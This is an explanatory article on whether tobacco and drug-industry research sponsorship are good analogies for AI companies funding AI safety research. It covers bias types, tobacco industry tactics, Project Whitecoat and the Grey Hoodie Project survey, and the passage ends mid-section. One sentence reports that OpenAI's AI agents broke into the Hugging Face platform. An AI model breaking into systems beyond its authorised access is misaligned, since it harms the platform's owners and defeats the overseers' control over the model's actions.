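# Tobacco and pharmaceutical research sponsorship as analogies for company funding of AI research

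## What is being compared

Research sponsorship is money or other support that a company gives to people who study subjects relevant to its business. Tobacco companies sponsored health research for decades while evidence mounted that smoking causes cancer. Drug companies sponsor many of the clinical trials of their own medicines. The developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (AI companies, for short), now sponsor research into the dangers of those models and how to reduce them.

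Critics of this arrangement have often compared it to the tobacco industry's sponsorship of research. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) compare technology companies to the makers of cigarettes, asbestos, fossil fuels and soft drinks, and expect the technology companies to interfere with evidence about their products in much the same way. Others compare it to the pharmaceutical industry's sponsorship instead, and some think neither industry is a good guide.

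The question became practical in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. CNBC reported in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that nobody had settled how to fund them. In late November, Bak-Coleman (2026) asked in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* who pays the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that had published conditions for such work. He described many of its members as closely tied to the industry and to charities of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct giving to where it does the most good.

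### What an argument from analogy claims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual form of such an argument. A known case (the source) resembles a new case (the target) in certain respects. The source has some further feature. The arguer concludes that the target has that feature too, or one like it. The philosopher Mary Hesse laid out arguments of this kind in columns, one for each case, and in her layout the tobacco comparison looks roughly like this:

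| | Tobacco companies and health science | AI companies and AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities | They sold the product under study | They sell the product under study |
| | Findings of harm threatened sales and invited regulation | Findings of harm can do the same |
| | They paid outside scientists | They pay outside scientists |
| Possible differences | The industry had no harmless cigarette to sell | Companies can repair some faults in a model; how many is in dispute |
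| | Scientists could study smokers without a company's permission | Much of the research needs the company's models |
| Unknown in the new case | Litigation brought the companies' motives to light | Most internal documents remain private |
| Inference | Company-backed science helped to delay action on smoking | Company-backed science may mislead in the same way |

Adding more similarities to the top of the table does not necessarily strengthen the argument. In the encyclopedia entry's example, "has the same colour as" behaves logically just like "is congruent with". But we shouldn't infer from flocks of white swans that congruent line segments come in groups, because the logical resemblance is irrelevant to whether they do.

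Hesse therefore added a causal condition, under which the shared features must be causally connected, in the known case, to the feature that the arguer wants to carry over. She also required that no essential part of that causal story be known to be missing from the new case. The analogy with AI thus requires not only that both industries gave money to universities, but that the money, or something that came with it, produced the misleading science about smoking, and that the same cause can operate in AI. If the decisive cause was instead that no cigarette could be made safe, the first row of differences matters a great deal.

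The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the causal condition too strict for some good arguments. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed rods would attract lightning because lightning shared a dozen properties with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, though he had no causal theory to connect them. A regular pattern can be enough to start with. If sponsored studies favour the sponsor in one industry after another, that is some reason to expect the same in the next, even before anyone has explained it. But Franklin ended his list of shared properties by calling for an experiment to test his prediction. The tobacco comparison needs far less support as a reason to examine AI research than as evidence that the research is already unsound.

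### Results, questions and reputation

Writers who use the tobacco analogy usually make several accusations at once. A letter to philosophy journals, quoted in the blog post *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, warns that industries have shaped the "research agendas and outputs" of whole fields. A company may affect a field's agenda without affecting its outputs, or the reverse, and it may gain from sponsorship without affecting either.

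The most familiar accusation is of sponsorship bias, the tendency of sponsored studies to reach results or conclusions that suit the sponsor more often than comparable independent studies do. The definition covers conclusions as well as results because two papers can report similar numbers and still give the reader different advice. A favourable finding in a single sponsored study is no evidence of bias, because the product may be as good as the study reports. An investigator needs to compare a set of sponsored studies with a set of independent ones on the same question. Medicine has such sets, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite work finding that research paid for by drug and device makers routinely reports greater effectiveness.

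Funding may instead change which questions scientists ask. This is called agenda bias, and it can occur even when each study is sound. The same paper gives the example of Coca-Cola, which has funded extensive research on the link between obesity and a sedentary life. That link may be real, but a literature with a great deal on exercise and little on sugar can still leave readers with a poor idea of why people gain weight.

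In AI safety, people suspect company funding of agenda bias more often than of producing false results. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* lists subjects that companies favour: the supervision of large current models, tests for dangerous capabilities, and certain kinds of interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. It says companies largely neglect others, such as the theory of alignment and robustness against deliberate attack. ARM Fund raises money for independent researchers, so it has an interest in the answer, and its list is an informed opinion, not a count of papers. Even a count would not settle the matter, because establishing agenda bias requires knowing what scientists would have studied under different funding, and there is rarely a control group for that. General figures give only the background. Elephant in the Lab's *Corporate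 influence as the modern thought police of AI research* reports that federally funded research and development in the United States fell from 1.86% of national output in 1964 to 0.63% in 2022.

Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, treat distorted or suppressed results as the more serious form of a problem that begins with skewed research agendas. The two are still worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. A public register of planned studies can expose results that a company withheld, but it does not address studies that nobody proposed.

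Another accusation is that sponsorship improves a company's reputation or delays regulation. A company can get these benefits even when the work it funds is excellent and wholly independent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare some academic partnerships to "greenwashing", in which a firm advertises small environmental measures to improve its image. They add that funded scientists can help an industry merely by persuading regulators that a controversy is still open.

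Here AI may not follow the tobacco pattern. Cigarette makers cast doubt on the harm, but Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies do nearly the opposite and flood public debate with possible future dangers. If he is right, research that takes those dangers seriously could serve a company's political purposes even if its results are unbiased. His argument does not bear on whether the research is correct. Evidence about lobbying should also be kept separate from evidence about research funding. The study described in University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* found officials moving into jobs at AI companies and large donations to political parties, which can affect legislation without any funding of research.

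### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a tie that could sway a researcher's judgement, whether or not it does. The term describes a person's situation, as when a judge's cousin appears in court, so saying that a researcher has one is not an accusation. A researcher with a conflict can still produce impeccable work. Sponsorship bias is a lean to one side in a body of sponsored research, and it can occur even when every contributor is honest.

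The definition leaves out motive because motive is a poor guide. Hagendorff and Meding review research on physicians, who commonly believe that small gifts do not influence them, although measurements indicate that they do. Much of this influence is unconscious, and people find respectable reasons for their choices afterwards. Hagendorff and Meding say that such biases need not reflect a lack of moral integrity. A researcher's sincere assurance that the money made no difference is therefore weak evidence that it didn't, though it is not a sign of bad faith.

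Disclosure, or stating one's funding and other ties in a publication, can be equally matter-of-fact. *INDRA* (2026) presents a tool, built on Anthropic's Claude model, for searching the archives of the tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical industries. The tool's makers state that Anthropic gave them no funding, free credits, technical help or editorial input, and that one of them serves as an expert witness for plaintiffs suing cigarette manufacturers. That tie is to the industry's opponents, but it belongs in the disclosure as much as a grant from a cigarette company would.

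### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics research here means research on the social effects of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and lack of accountability. AI safety research is work on preventing serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment, which Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, explains as keeping a system's actions consistent with human goals, values and intentions. It also includes interpretability and evaluation, which tests what a model can and will do.

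The border between AI ethics and AI safety is not sharp, and a test for whether a chatbot gives harmful advice could belong to either field. But the two fields developed with different funders and different relations to the companies, and the early tobacco comparisons were about AI ethics. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) discusses corporate money in the study of fairness and responsible AI, and it predates most of today's funding for safety. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention AI but draw most of their detailed cases from social media, particularly Meta. Neither paper measured anything about AI safety research. Citing them on that subject makes a further analogy, from one part of the technology industry to another, which needs its own defence.

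### How company money reaches AI safety research

The simplest way for AI companies to fund safety research is to employ the researchers. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) describe how AI research in general has moved from universities to private laboratories that hold the data, computing power and engineers. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is an extreme case. According to Singh, it has raised a reported $8 billion and describes a safe superintelligence as its only goal and only product. At such a company, it is hard to separate safety research from product development, whereas lung cancer research was seldom hard to distinguish from the development of tobacco products.

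With grants and fellowships, outsiders do the work and the company chooses among the applicants. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites proposals on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download. It suggests subjects, including how alignment fails and how to forecast risk, and allows others. Companies also make far larger cash commitments that do not fund safety research in the sense used here. Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) reports that Anthropic has set aside $200 million to study and address the effects of AI on the labour market. The company's $150 million fellowship, Claude Corps, places early-career workers at nonprofits to help those organisations use AI. Large totals for "AI research funding" or "fellowships" can easily include such programmes.

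Support in kind is easy to overlook, because no money changes hands. The Thinking Machines grants, for example, consist of up to $50,000 in credits for the company's own platform for customising models. Free access to models is another form of such support. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, says that it refuses funding from AI companies, but the companies supply it with substantial free tokens (the units of text by which they meter the use of a model) for testing, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Whether METR is company-funded depends on whether one counts the tokens as funding. *INDRA* rules out free credits by name, evidently on the assumption that readers would want to know about such support.

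Companies also pool their money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs an AI Safety Fund, which was announced with $10 million. ARM Fund describes it as focused mainly on tests for dangerous capabilities and on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). A joint fund separates the researcher somewhat from any one company, but a preference that all the contributors share can still influence the fund.

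The least direct route is through shareholders in AI companies who give to charity. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker associated with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, made a $36 million grant to Redwood Research. Redwood is one of two groups that OpenAI called in after its AI agents broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, uses the grant to argue that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Moskovitz holds Anthropic shares through a foundation and says that he gets no personal benefit from them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving, so the connection is through Moskovitz's holdings, and nobody has traced the Redwood grant to Anthropic stock.

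The sums could become much larger. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Canelakes notes that the pledges are not legally binding and that the founders have not decided on recipients, so the figure should not be counted as money for AI safety. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* adds that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) guesses that several of the field's existing donors already have much of their wealth in AI, but no published accounts confirm this.

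### Three views

If the tobacco analogy holds, AI companies fund research on the harms of their own products with the same incentives as cigarette makers had, and scientists should expect the same damage and keep their distance. On the drug-company view, the sponsor needs real research to make something useful but tilts that research in its own favour, which calls for strict rules more than a ban. (Critics told CNBC that self-policing by AI companies is like selling medicines without regulatory clearance, but that comparison is about product approval, not who pays for the studies.) A third view is that AI safety funding differs from both in motive and structure, because a company has its own reasons to want a safe model and much of the research is an attempt to build one. A commenter in the forum thread *ceselder's shortform* argued similarly that tobacco companies would have been interested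 in making cigarettes harmless if they had been able to.

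## How tobacco companies paid for science

The history behind the tobacco analogy begins with research that cigarette makers had not paid for and could not stop. In 1939 the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper linking smoking to lung cancer. An article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) confirmed the link in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, and more studies followed. *Reader's Digest* reported the findings to a mass readership in an article called "Cancer by the Carton".

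On 15 December 1953 the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. PBS's *A Council of War* describes them as afraid for their industry's existence. They turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which wrote in a memo nine days later of "a serious problem of public relations". The firm's head, John W. Hill, persuaded them that supporting science was better than shunning it. Only attacking their critics would make the companies look self-interested, while paying for research would let them treat the question of whether smoking was harmful as serious and ask everyone to wait for the answer.

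### The Frank Statement

On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million people. In it they disputed the recent cancer studies and promised to pay for research that would find the truth. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, to do this. Minnesota Daily's *Tobacco funds school research* cites a council report saying the council had spent more than $300 million on research in total.

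The promise was useful to the companies before scientists had spent any of the money. Journalists reporting a new cancer finding could now get a scientific-sounding reply from the industry. Legislators who did not want to act had a respectable reason to wait. In court, where a smoker had to prove that cigarettes had caused the illness, the companies could argue that the cause was still under investigation and that they were helping to investigate it. Lawsuits soon followed, including one that a plaintiff named Deutsch filed against R.J. Reynolds and Liggett & Myers in June 1954. The Spokesman-Review reports that by 1958 the four major companies and their lawyers had agreed to share cancer literature that might help any of them defend against such claims.

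Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described the approach in a 1972 memo to the institute's president. In the passage that SourceWatch reproduces, he wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had followed a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He listed encouraging objective scientific research as part of the strategy, and the research only had to be unfinished to help create doubt.

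The memo became evidence in a racketeering suit the US government brought against the industry in 1999. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had gone further than Panzer described by falsely denying and distorting the link between smoking and disease for decades.

### The council and its scientific advisers

The council had a board of outside scientists, and its last scientific director, Harmon McAllister, defended it at the trial. *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D* describes a procedure much like a research charity's. Scientists applied for grants, the advisory board ranked the applications, and the scientific director decided, on the board's advice, which to fund and how much to give. McAllister had never worked for a tobacco company. He had been a biochemist at Wayne State University, where he had grants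 from the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, and a member of the council's board had told him about the job. The defence also pointed to board members who came from the government's National Cancer Institute and to papers by grantees that reported links between smoking and disease.

McAllister was not a neutral witness, since by then he was a paid consultant to the dissolved council and had testified at seven trials. Even if his account of the procedure was accurate in every detail, it did not answer the main criticism, that a large share of the grants went to good research, much of it basic biology, with little bearing on smoking and health.

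The size of that share depends on what counts as relevant, and McAllister disputed the criticism. His own research shows why relevance is hard to judge. He told the court that his group at Wayne State had studied how the body makes proteins, hoping to learn something about the mechanism of cancer. That description is fair, and such work may be worth funding even if it doesn't help a smoker decide whether to stop. But if that hope makes the work relevant to smoking, then most of biochemistry is relevant too.

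Such grants were unlikely to produce findings the companies didn't want. They also gave the industry respected names and a list of projects to cite when asked what it was doing about cancer. Research into other causes of the same diseases could help the companies more, by drawing attention away from cigarettes. In a memo quoted by Minnesota Daily, an unnamed Philip Morris executive wrote that the council "was set up as an industry shield". McAllister's evidence about the scientists' quality is compatible with this remark, because eminent and honest scientists make a better shield.

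### Projects that lawyers chose

Some of the money bypassed the advisory board. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported, based on files from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, that top industry lawyers had made "special project" grants to scores of scientists and research organisations during the 1970s and 1980s. In a 1978 memo, the company's general counsel, Ernest Pepples, wrote that some of these projects were meant to find scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry in lawsuits or before legislators.

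The industry could thus use a special project to prepare a witness. A scientist who had spent several years on an industry grant, studying a cause of lung cancer other than smoking, could tell a jury or a committee about his own research. The council's name on the grant also gave the work some of the reputation that the advisory board had earned with its ordinary grants.

*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examined how the lawyers selected projects and how the industry used the results to influence public policy. The U.S. Department of Justice (2003) included the special projects in its case and alleged that the industry reported on them to its Committee of Counsel, a group of company lawyers. These were one party's claims in a lawsuit, but Kessler's ruling contains findings on the lawyers' involvement in the special projects, the development of witnesses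 and several "special accounts" that lawyers controlled.

In the passage quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, she found that the lawyers had paid witnesses enormous fees and often hidden the witnesses' ties to the industry. She also found that they had carried out policies of destroying documents and made baseless claims of attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential. Lawyers who managed research could try to claim this privilege for scientific correspondence, which an ordinary research department could not easily do.

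### Second-hand smoke and Project Whitecoat

In the 1980s, evidence that second-hand smoke harms other people weakened the companies' long-standing argument that adults had a right to smoke. This evidence was easier to dispute than the evidence about smoking itself, because the risk to any one person is small. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, put the lung cancer risk at about that of smoking a fifth of a cigarette a day. Law was reviewing a book by P.N. Lee, who denied the hazard without telling readers that he was a consultant to the tobacco industry.

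In 1986, *The Times* of London reported that research on over 12,000 people had found "no significant danger" from passive smoking. Three days later, the industry-funded Tobacco Advisory Council was using the report. Peto and Doll (1986), in *Passive smoking*, explained that the lung cancer estimate came from only 47 married non-smokers with the disease. The study estimated that non-smokers married to smokers had 1.1 times the risk of other non-smokers, with confidence limits of 0.5 and 2.4, so it could neither demonstrate an effect nor rule out a substantial one.

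Philip Morris wanted a more reliable source of favourable opinion. At a 1988 meeting, it presented British tobacco companies with a worldwide strategy on second-hand smoke and asked them to help pay for it, according to SourceWatch's *Whitecoat Project*. As *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* describes it, the plan was to set up regional teams of "independent" experts under a coordinating scientist and American lawyers.

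Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science* describes the recruitment using one participant's notes. The organisers would obtain candidates' CVs and remove obvious "anti-smokers" and people with "unsuitable backgrounds". Philip Morris scientists would set the general direction of the research, and lawyers would then filter out sensitive areas. The notes list 18 scientists, mostly at British universities, as possible consultants, though being listed does not prove that a scientist took part.

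In 1990 the American law firm Covington & Burling claimed to its client Philip Morris that one consultant was advising a House of Commons committee and that another had become an editor of *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal. The Times' *Tobacco firm had secret army of scientists in smoke battle* adds that Philip Morris had founded its own "learned society" in Geneva, which published papers. The law firm had reason to exaggerate what its client's money had bought, but its claims still show that Philip Morris wanted people who could speak to legislators and in medical journals without appearing to speak for a tobacco company.

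The programme in Asia had similar aims. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* describes consultants from five countries who were paid through Covington & Burling. The consultants emphasised outdoor pollution, promoted ineffective ventilation, and attended at least 34 conferences between 1988 and 1990. The companies arranged media tours for them and encouraged them to seek research assignments from government bodies, which would make the group more credible in later debates over smoking bans.

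It is harder to say how much of this work reached the press. Kennedy and Bero (1999) examined 272 newspaper and magazine articles on passive smoking from 1981 to 1994 and found that 62% presented the research as controversial. Industry representatives appeared in 52% of the newspaper articles and 12% of the magazine articles. Of the 121 studies that journalists cited, only 15 came from industry-sponsored projects or publications, so the impression of controversy seems to have depended more on spokesmen than on sponsored papers. Magazines that accepted tobacco advertising were also more likely to call the research controversial, though advertising is a different kind of influence from research funding.

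### Barnes and Bero's study of reviews

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, published in JAMA in 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California measured the tobacco industry's presence in the scientific literature. They searched the Medline and Embase databases and a collection of symposium proceedings for review articles, which summarise existing research, and found 106 in English from 1980 to 1995.

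They classed a review as industry-affiliated if they knew that an author had received tobacco industry funding or taken part in activities that the industry sponsored. Two trained assessors scored the quality of each review by a written protocol, without knowing the study's hypotheses or who had written the articles. The assessors and one of the researchers then classified the conclusions. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) gives the counts for each group:

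| Authors | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful | Did not conclude this | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the tobacco industry | 29 (94%) | 2 | 31 |
| No known affiliation | 10 (13%) | 65 | 75 |

Barnes and Bero then adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year, and peer-review status. Affiliation was the only factor associated with finding no harm, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). The interval is wide because only two affiliated reviews found harm.

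The BMJ mistakenly reported the odds ratio as "88 times more likely". Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. They were 29 to 2 in one group and 10 to 65 in the other, which gives a very large ratio, but 94% is only about seven times 13%. That is still a large difference, and most readers could not allow for it because three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding.

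The study cannot show whether industry money changed what authors wrote or the industry looked for authors who already doubted the harm, as the screening in Project Whitecoat suggests. It also counts both long-term consultants and people who spoke at one sponsored symposium as affiliated. If some of the ten other authors who found no harm had secret ties, the true contrast was larger. But the 31 affiliated articles represent fewer independent cases than they seem to if a few prolific authors wrote several of them.

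It is also a study of reviews, whose authors have a lot of freedom to choose and weigh evidence. It does not test whether the industry's money distorted the data in original experiments.

### How the intent became known

Barnes and Bero could say only that the industry "may be attempting" to flood the literature with sympathetic reviews. Published articles can reveal a pattern, but finding out whether a company planned it requires the company's own records. An observer in 1980 who knew only the council's board, grants and publications could reasonably have taken it for a research charity that happened to be funded by tobacco companies.

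The records came out mainly through litigation. For years the companies' lawyers kept most of them private by claiming privilege. Then Judge H. Lee Sarokin ordered the release of a small set in a New Jersey lung cancer case. In 1998 a settlement with the state of Minnesota required six companies to open millions of pages to the public, and a wider settlement that year put many of the files online. Some records also came out through leaks. The 1995 JAMA article on the lawyers used papers from an anonymous source, from Congress and from a former officer of British American Tobacco. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* credits that year's first research on internal documents with turning public health experts away from partnership with the industry.

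These files are not a fair sample of what the companies thought, because the lawyers destroyed some documents and historians naturally quote the most incriminating of those that survive. A trial offers some protection against this, because the companies could answer the evidence. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*, Kessler found a scheme to defraud consumers in most of the areas that the government alleged, and the appeals court upheld her findings in part. She also ordered the companies to keep making their litigation documents public for 15 years. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, the 1998 settlement had already dissolved the council, along with the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, which three cigarette companies had founded in 1988. Kessler barred the American companies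 from recreating them. Arguments over tobacco-funded science have continued, most recently over Philip Morris International's Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, and some journals now refuse such research.

### What was peculiar to tobacco

Cigarettes harm people who use them as the maker intends, so an accurate study of smoking was almost certain to produce findings unfavorable to the sponsor, unlike an accurate study of a medicine that works. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that around 1970 the National Cancer Institute hoped for a less hazardous cigarette and invited tobacco companies to help plan it, assuming that they wanted one and knew how to make it. The companies sold filters to worried smokers, but nobody produced a safe cigarette.

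The companies also knew more than they admitted. Kessler found that the evidence against smoking grew between 1953 and 1964, although scientists had not yet reached a consensus. The companies privately recognised that the evidence was growing but publicly denied it. After the Surgeon General's 1964 report, which Kessler treated as the scientific consensus, they were denying settled science. The Spokesman-Review reports that British American Tobacco considered breaking ranks in 1980 and admitting that smoking causes cancer.

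Finally, competitors acted together. The Plaza Hotel meeting, the joint council and the shared legal defence supported Kessler's finding of a common enterprise, and *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs* quotes the court's description of a "lengthy, unlawful conspiracy to deceive the American public". A company can fund distracting or inconclusive research without conspiring with its competitors, and even while sincerely doubting that its product is harmful. Someone who accuses another industry of following the tobacco plan is therefore also alleging that its companies coordinated and privately knew of the harm, and needs evidence of both.

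The sugar industry set up a joint research foundation in 1943, eleven years before the cigarette makers set up theirs. In 1954 the tobacco committee hired the sugar foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, who was still on the staff when McAllister arrived in 1983.

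## The case that technology companies fund AI research as tobacco companies funded science

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, brothers Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compare technology companies' spending on universities with the tobacco industry's. Mohamed was a doctoral student in machine learning at the University of Toronto, and Moustafa was at Harvard Medical School. They released a first version in 2020 and the final one in 2021. The title is a play on the tobacco industry's Project Whitecoat.

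The Abdalla brothers ask the reader to imagine a conference where 10,000 health policy researchers discuss, among other things, the effects of increased smoking. Tobacco companies have paid for much of the conference and funded many of the speakers. Public health researchers would find this unacceptable, but the brothers argue that machine learning researchers discuss the ethics of AI at conferences with much the same funding arrangements.

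*The Grey Hoodie Project* defines "Big Tech" as fourteen companies: Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Huawei, Samsung, Uber, Alibaba, Element AI and OpenAI. Mohamed Abdalla said in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), that he and his co-author had asked researchers in their department which companies belonged on the list. They left out doubtful cases such as Oracle and Netflix. The list includes Google and OpenAI, but most of the fourteen companies do not develop the most capable models.

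Abdalla and Abdalla argue that industry money warps research through its incentives, whether or not anyone intends it to. They say that they cannot prove, and do not claim, that Big Tech is deliberately trying to influence academia, because no court has forced technology companies to open their files as litigation forced tobacco companies to. Elsewhere, however, they write that Big Tech finds and uses sympathetic academics "in the same way" as the tobacco industry did, which suggests some intent. Their argument is best judged on the claim about incentives, since that is the one their evidence could support.

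They also point out that Google itself has used similar reasoning. When the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit, criticised Google's funding of academics, Google questioned the group's work because its funders included Oracle, which stood to gain from harm to Google.

### The four goals

The Abdallas identify four goals that tobacco companies pursued by funding universities: to look socially responsible, to influence universities' events and decisions, to influence what individual scientists studied, and to find sympathetic academics who could be useful. The brothers then look for examples of each in the technology industry.

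Proponents of the comparison say both industries have used research funding to improve their public image. They cite a 1990 trial in Mississippi where jurors were given a list of the universities and medical schools that had received tobacco industry grants. Google has similarly publicised the number of papers it releases on responsible AI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that independent academics would study the abuse of social media in elections and that Facebook would have no prior control over what they published.

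The closest counterpart they find to the Council for Tobacco Research is the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. Universities and civil liberties groups also joined. The human rights organisation Access Now resigned from the partnership in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. The partnership's director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that changing the behaviour of such companies takes time. Both bodies could lend companies respectability, but they did different work. The council mainly gave grants and paid for a large body of science, which the partnership did not do. The partnership's stated purpose was to study AI and formulate good practice.

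The comparison is weaker for influence over universities' events and decisions. Imperial Tobacco withdrew its usual support for a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. For technology companies, Abdalla and Abdalla report that at least two of the fourteen had been among the top sponsors of NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, since 2015. Only one of the ethics workshops held there from 2015 to 2019 had no organiser with a current or recent tie to the companies, and four heads of AI at large banks ran it. These figures make it plausible that the companies could influence a conference's programme, but they are not evidence that any of them punished a university for its students' actions, as Imperial did.

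For the last goal, finding sympathetic academics, the brothers cite a former member of Google's policy and public relations department who described deliberately using a professor to influence policy. Google had said that its collaborations with universities "are not driven by policy influence in any way". The New Statesman adds a leaked document from October 2020, in which Google planned to use "academic allies" to resist the European Commission's plans to increase competition in digital advertising. Of the evidence in this case, the document is the most similar to a tobacco company memo, though it concerns competition policy and not research on the harms of AI.

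### The faculty survey

To see how many individual scientists had received company money, Abdalla and Abdalla listed the 267 tenure-track research faculty in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched the professors' published CVs and websites for grants or awards from the fourteen companies at any point in their careers. They marked a professor "unknown" if they found too little information to tell. They also identified those who worked on AI and those who had published at least one recent paper on its ethics or social effects.

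| Faculty | Company money | None found | Unknown | Share of those known | Possible share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% to 74% |
| At least one AI ethics paper | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% to 71% |

The last column gives the share if none of the researchers whose funding is unknown had company money, and the share if all of them did. Funding was known for 33 of the 49 ethics researchers, and 19 of those 33 (58%) had received company money. If none of the other 16 had, the share is 19 of 49, or 39%. If all of them had, it is 35 of 49, or 71%.

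The true figure could be anywhere in that range, and there is no good reason to assume that professors whose funding is unknown resemble the rest. Professors who win a Google award have a reason to list it, so those who list nothing may be less likely to have won one. But the brothers treated published CVs as complete, so they would have wrongly counted anyone who left an award off as a "no".

The survey gives no sign that the companies singled out ethics researchers for grants. Ethics researchers seem to receive company money more often than computer scientists in general (58% against 52%), but the share among AI faculty is also 58%. The brothers included the AI figures because the companies have an obvious reason to fund AI research of every kind. The ethics and AI groups overlap, but removing the overlap probably makes little difference. If all the ethics researchers also work on AI, 29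 of the remaining 50 AI faculty received company money, which is again 58%.

A broader count, which adds graduate funding and any past job with the companies, does show a difference. Among those with enough information, 84% of all faculty, 88% of AI faculty, and 97% of ethics researchers (32 of 33) had such a tie. At the AI faculty rate, about four of the 33 would have had no tie, instead of one, so the difference depends on about three people. The count also includes internships, so Mohamed Abdalla, who interned at Google in 2017, would count as having a tie.

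The brothers also did a smaller survey of commentary in *Nature* and *Science*. They found 17 pieces by academics or industry researchers on the social effects of AI, and 10 had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to the companies. Pieces with more authors are more likely to meet this test, whatever their argument.

All these figures measure contact with companies over a career. A professor who had a hardware grant fifteen years ago counts the same as one whose present work on fairness depends on Google. The brothers did not classify the professors' conclusions, as Barnes and Bero did with reviews of passive smoking, so their data cannot be used to compare the conclusions of professors with and without ties. They found that conflicts of interest were common in four departments, but they did not measure sponsorship bias or agenda bias, which later researchers have tried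 to measure.

At NeurIPS in 2020, the computer scientist Rediet Abebe said that one person might keep funding separate from research, but that if many people take money from the same source, there will be "a communal shift" towards work that serves the funder, VentureBeat reported. This shift would be agenda bias, and it could happen even if no individual researcher were biased. Abebe said that she would refuse funding from Google.

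Others have often overstated the survey's numbers. A summary of a WIRED article in Slashdot's *Many Top AI Researchers Get Financial Backing From Big Tech* gives 58% as the share of all faculty at the four universities who had received support from the companies. In the published paper, 29% of all faculty are known to have received grants or awards, or 52% excluding those whose funding is unknown.

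### An account from the MIT Media Lab

Suspicion of company-funded ethics was already common when the brothers wrote. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused companies of "ethics washing", or funding academic debate to stall real regulation by creating an illusion of action.

Later that year Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate student at MIT, made a similar accusation in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). Ochigame had worked for 14 months in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, and left when Ito's financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein became public.

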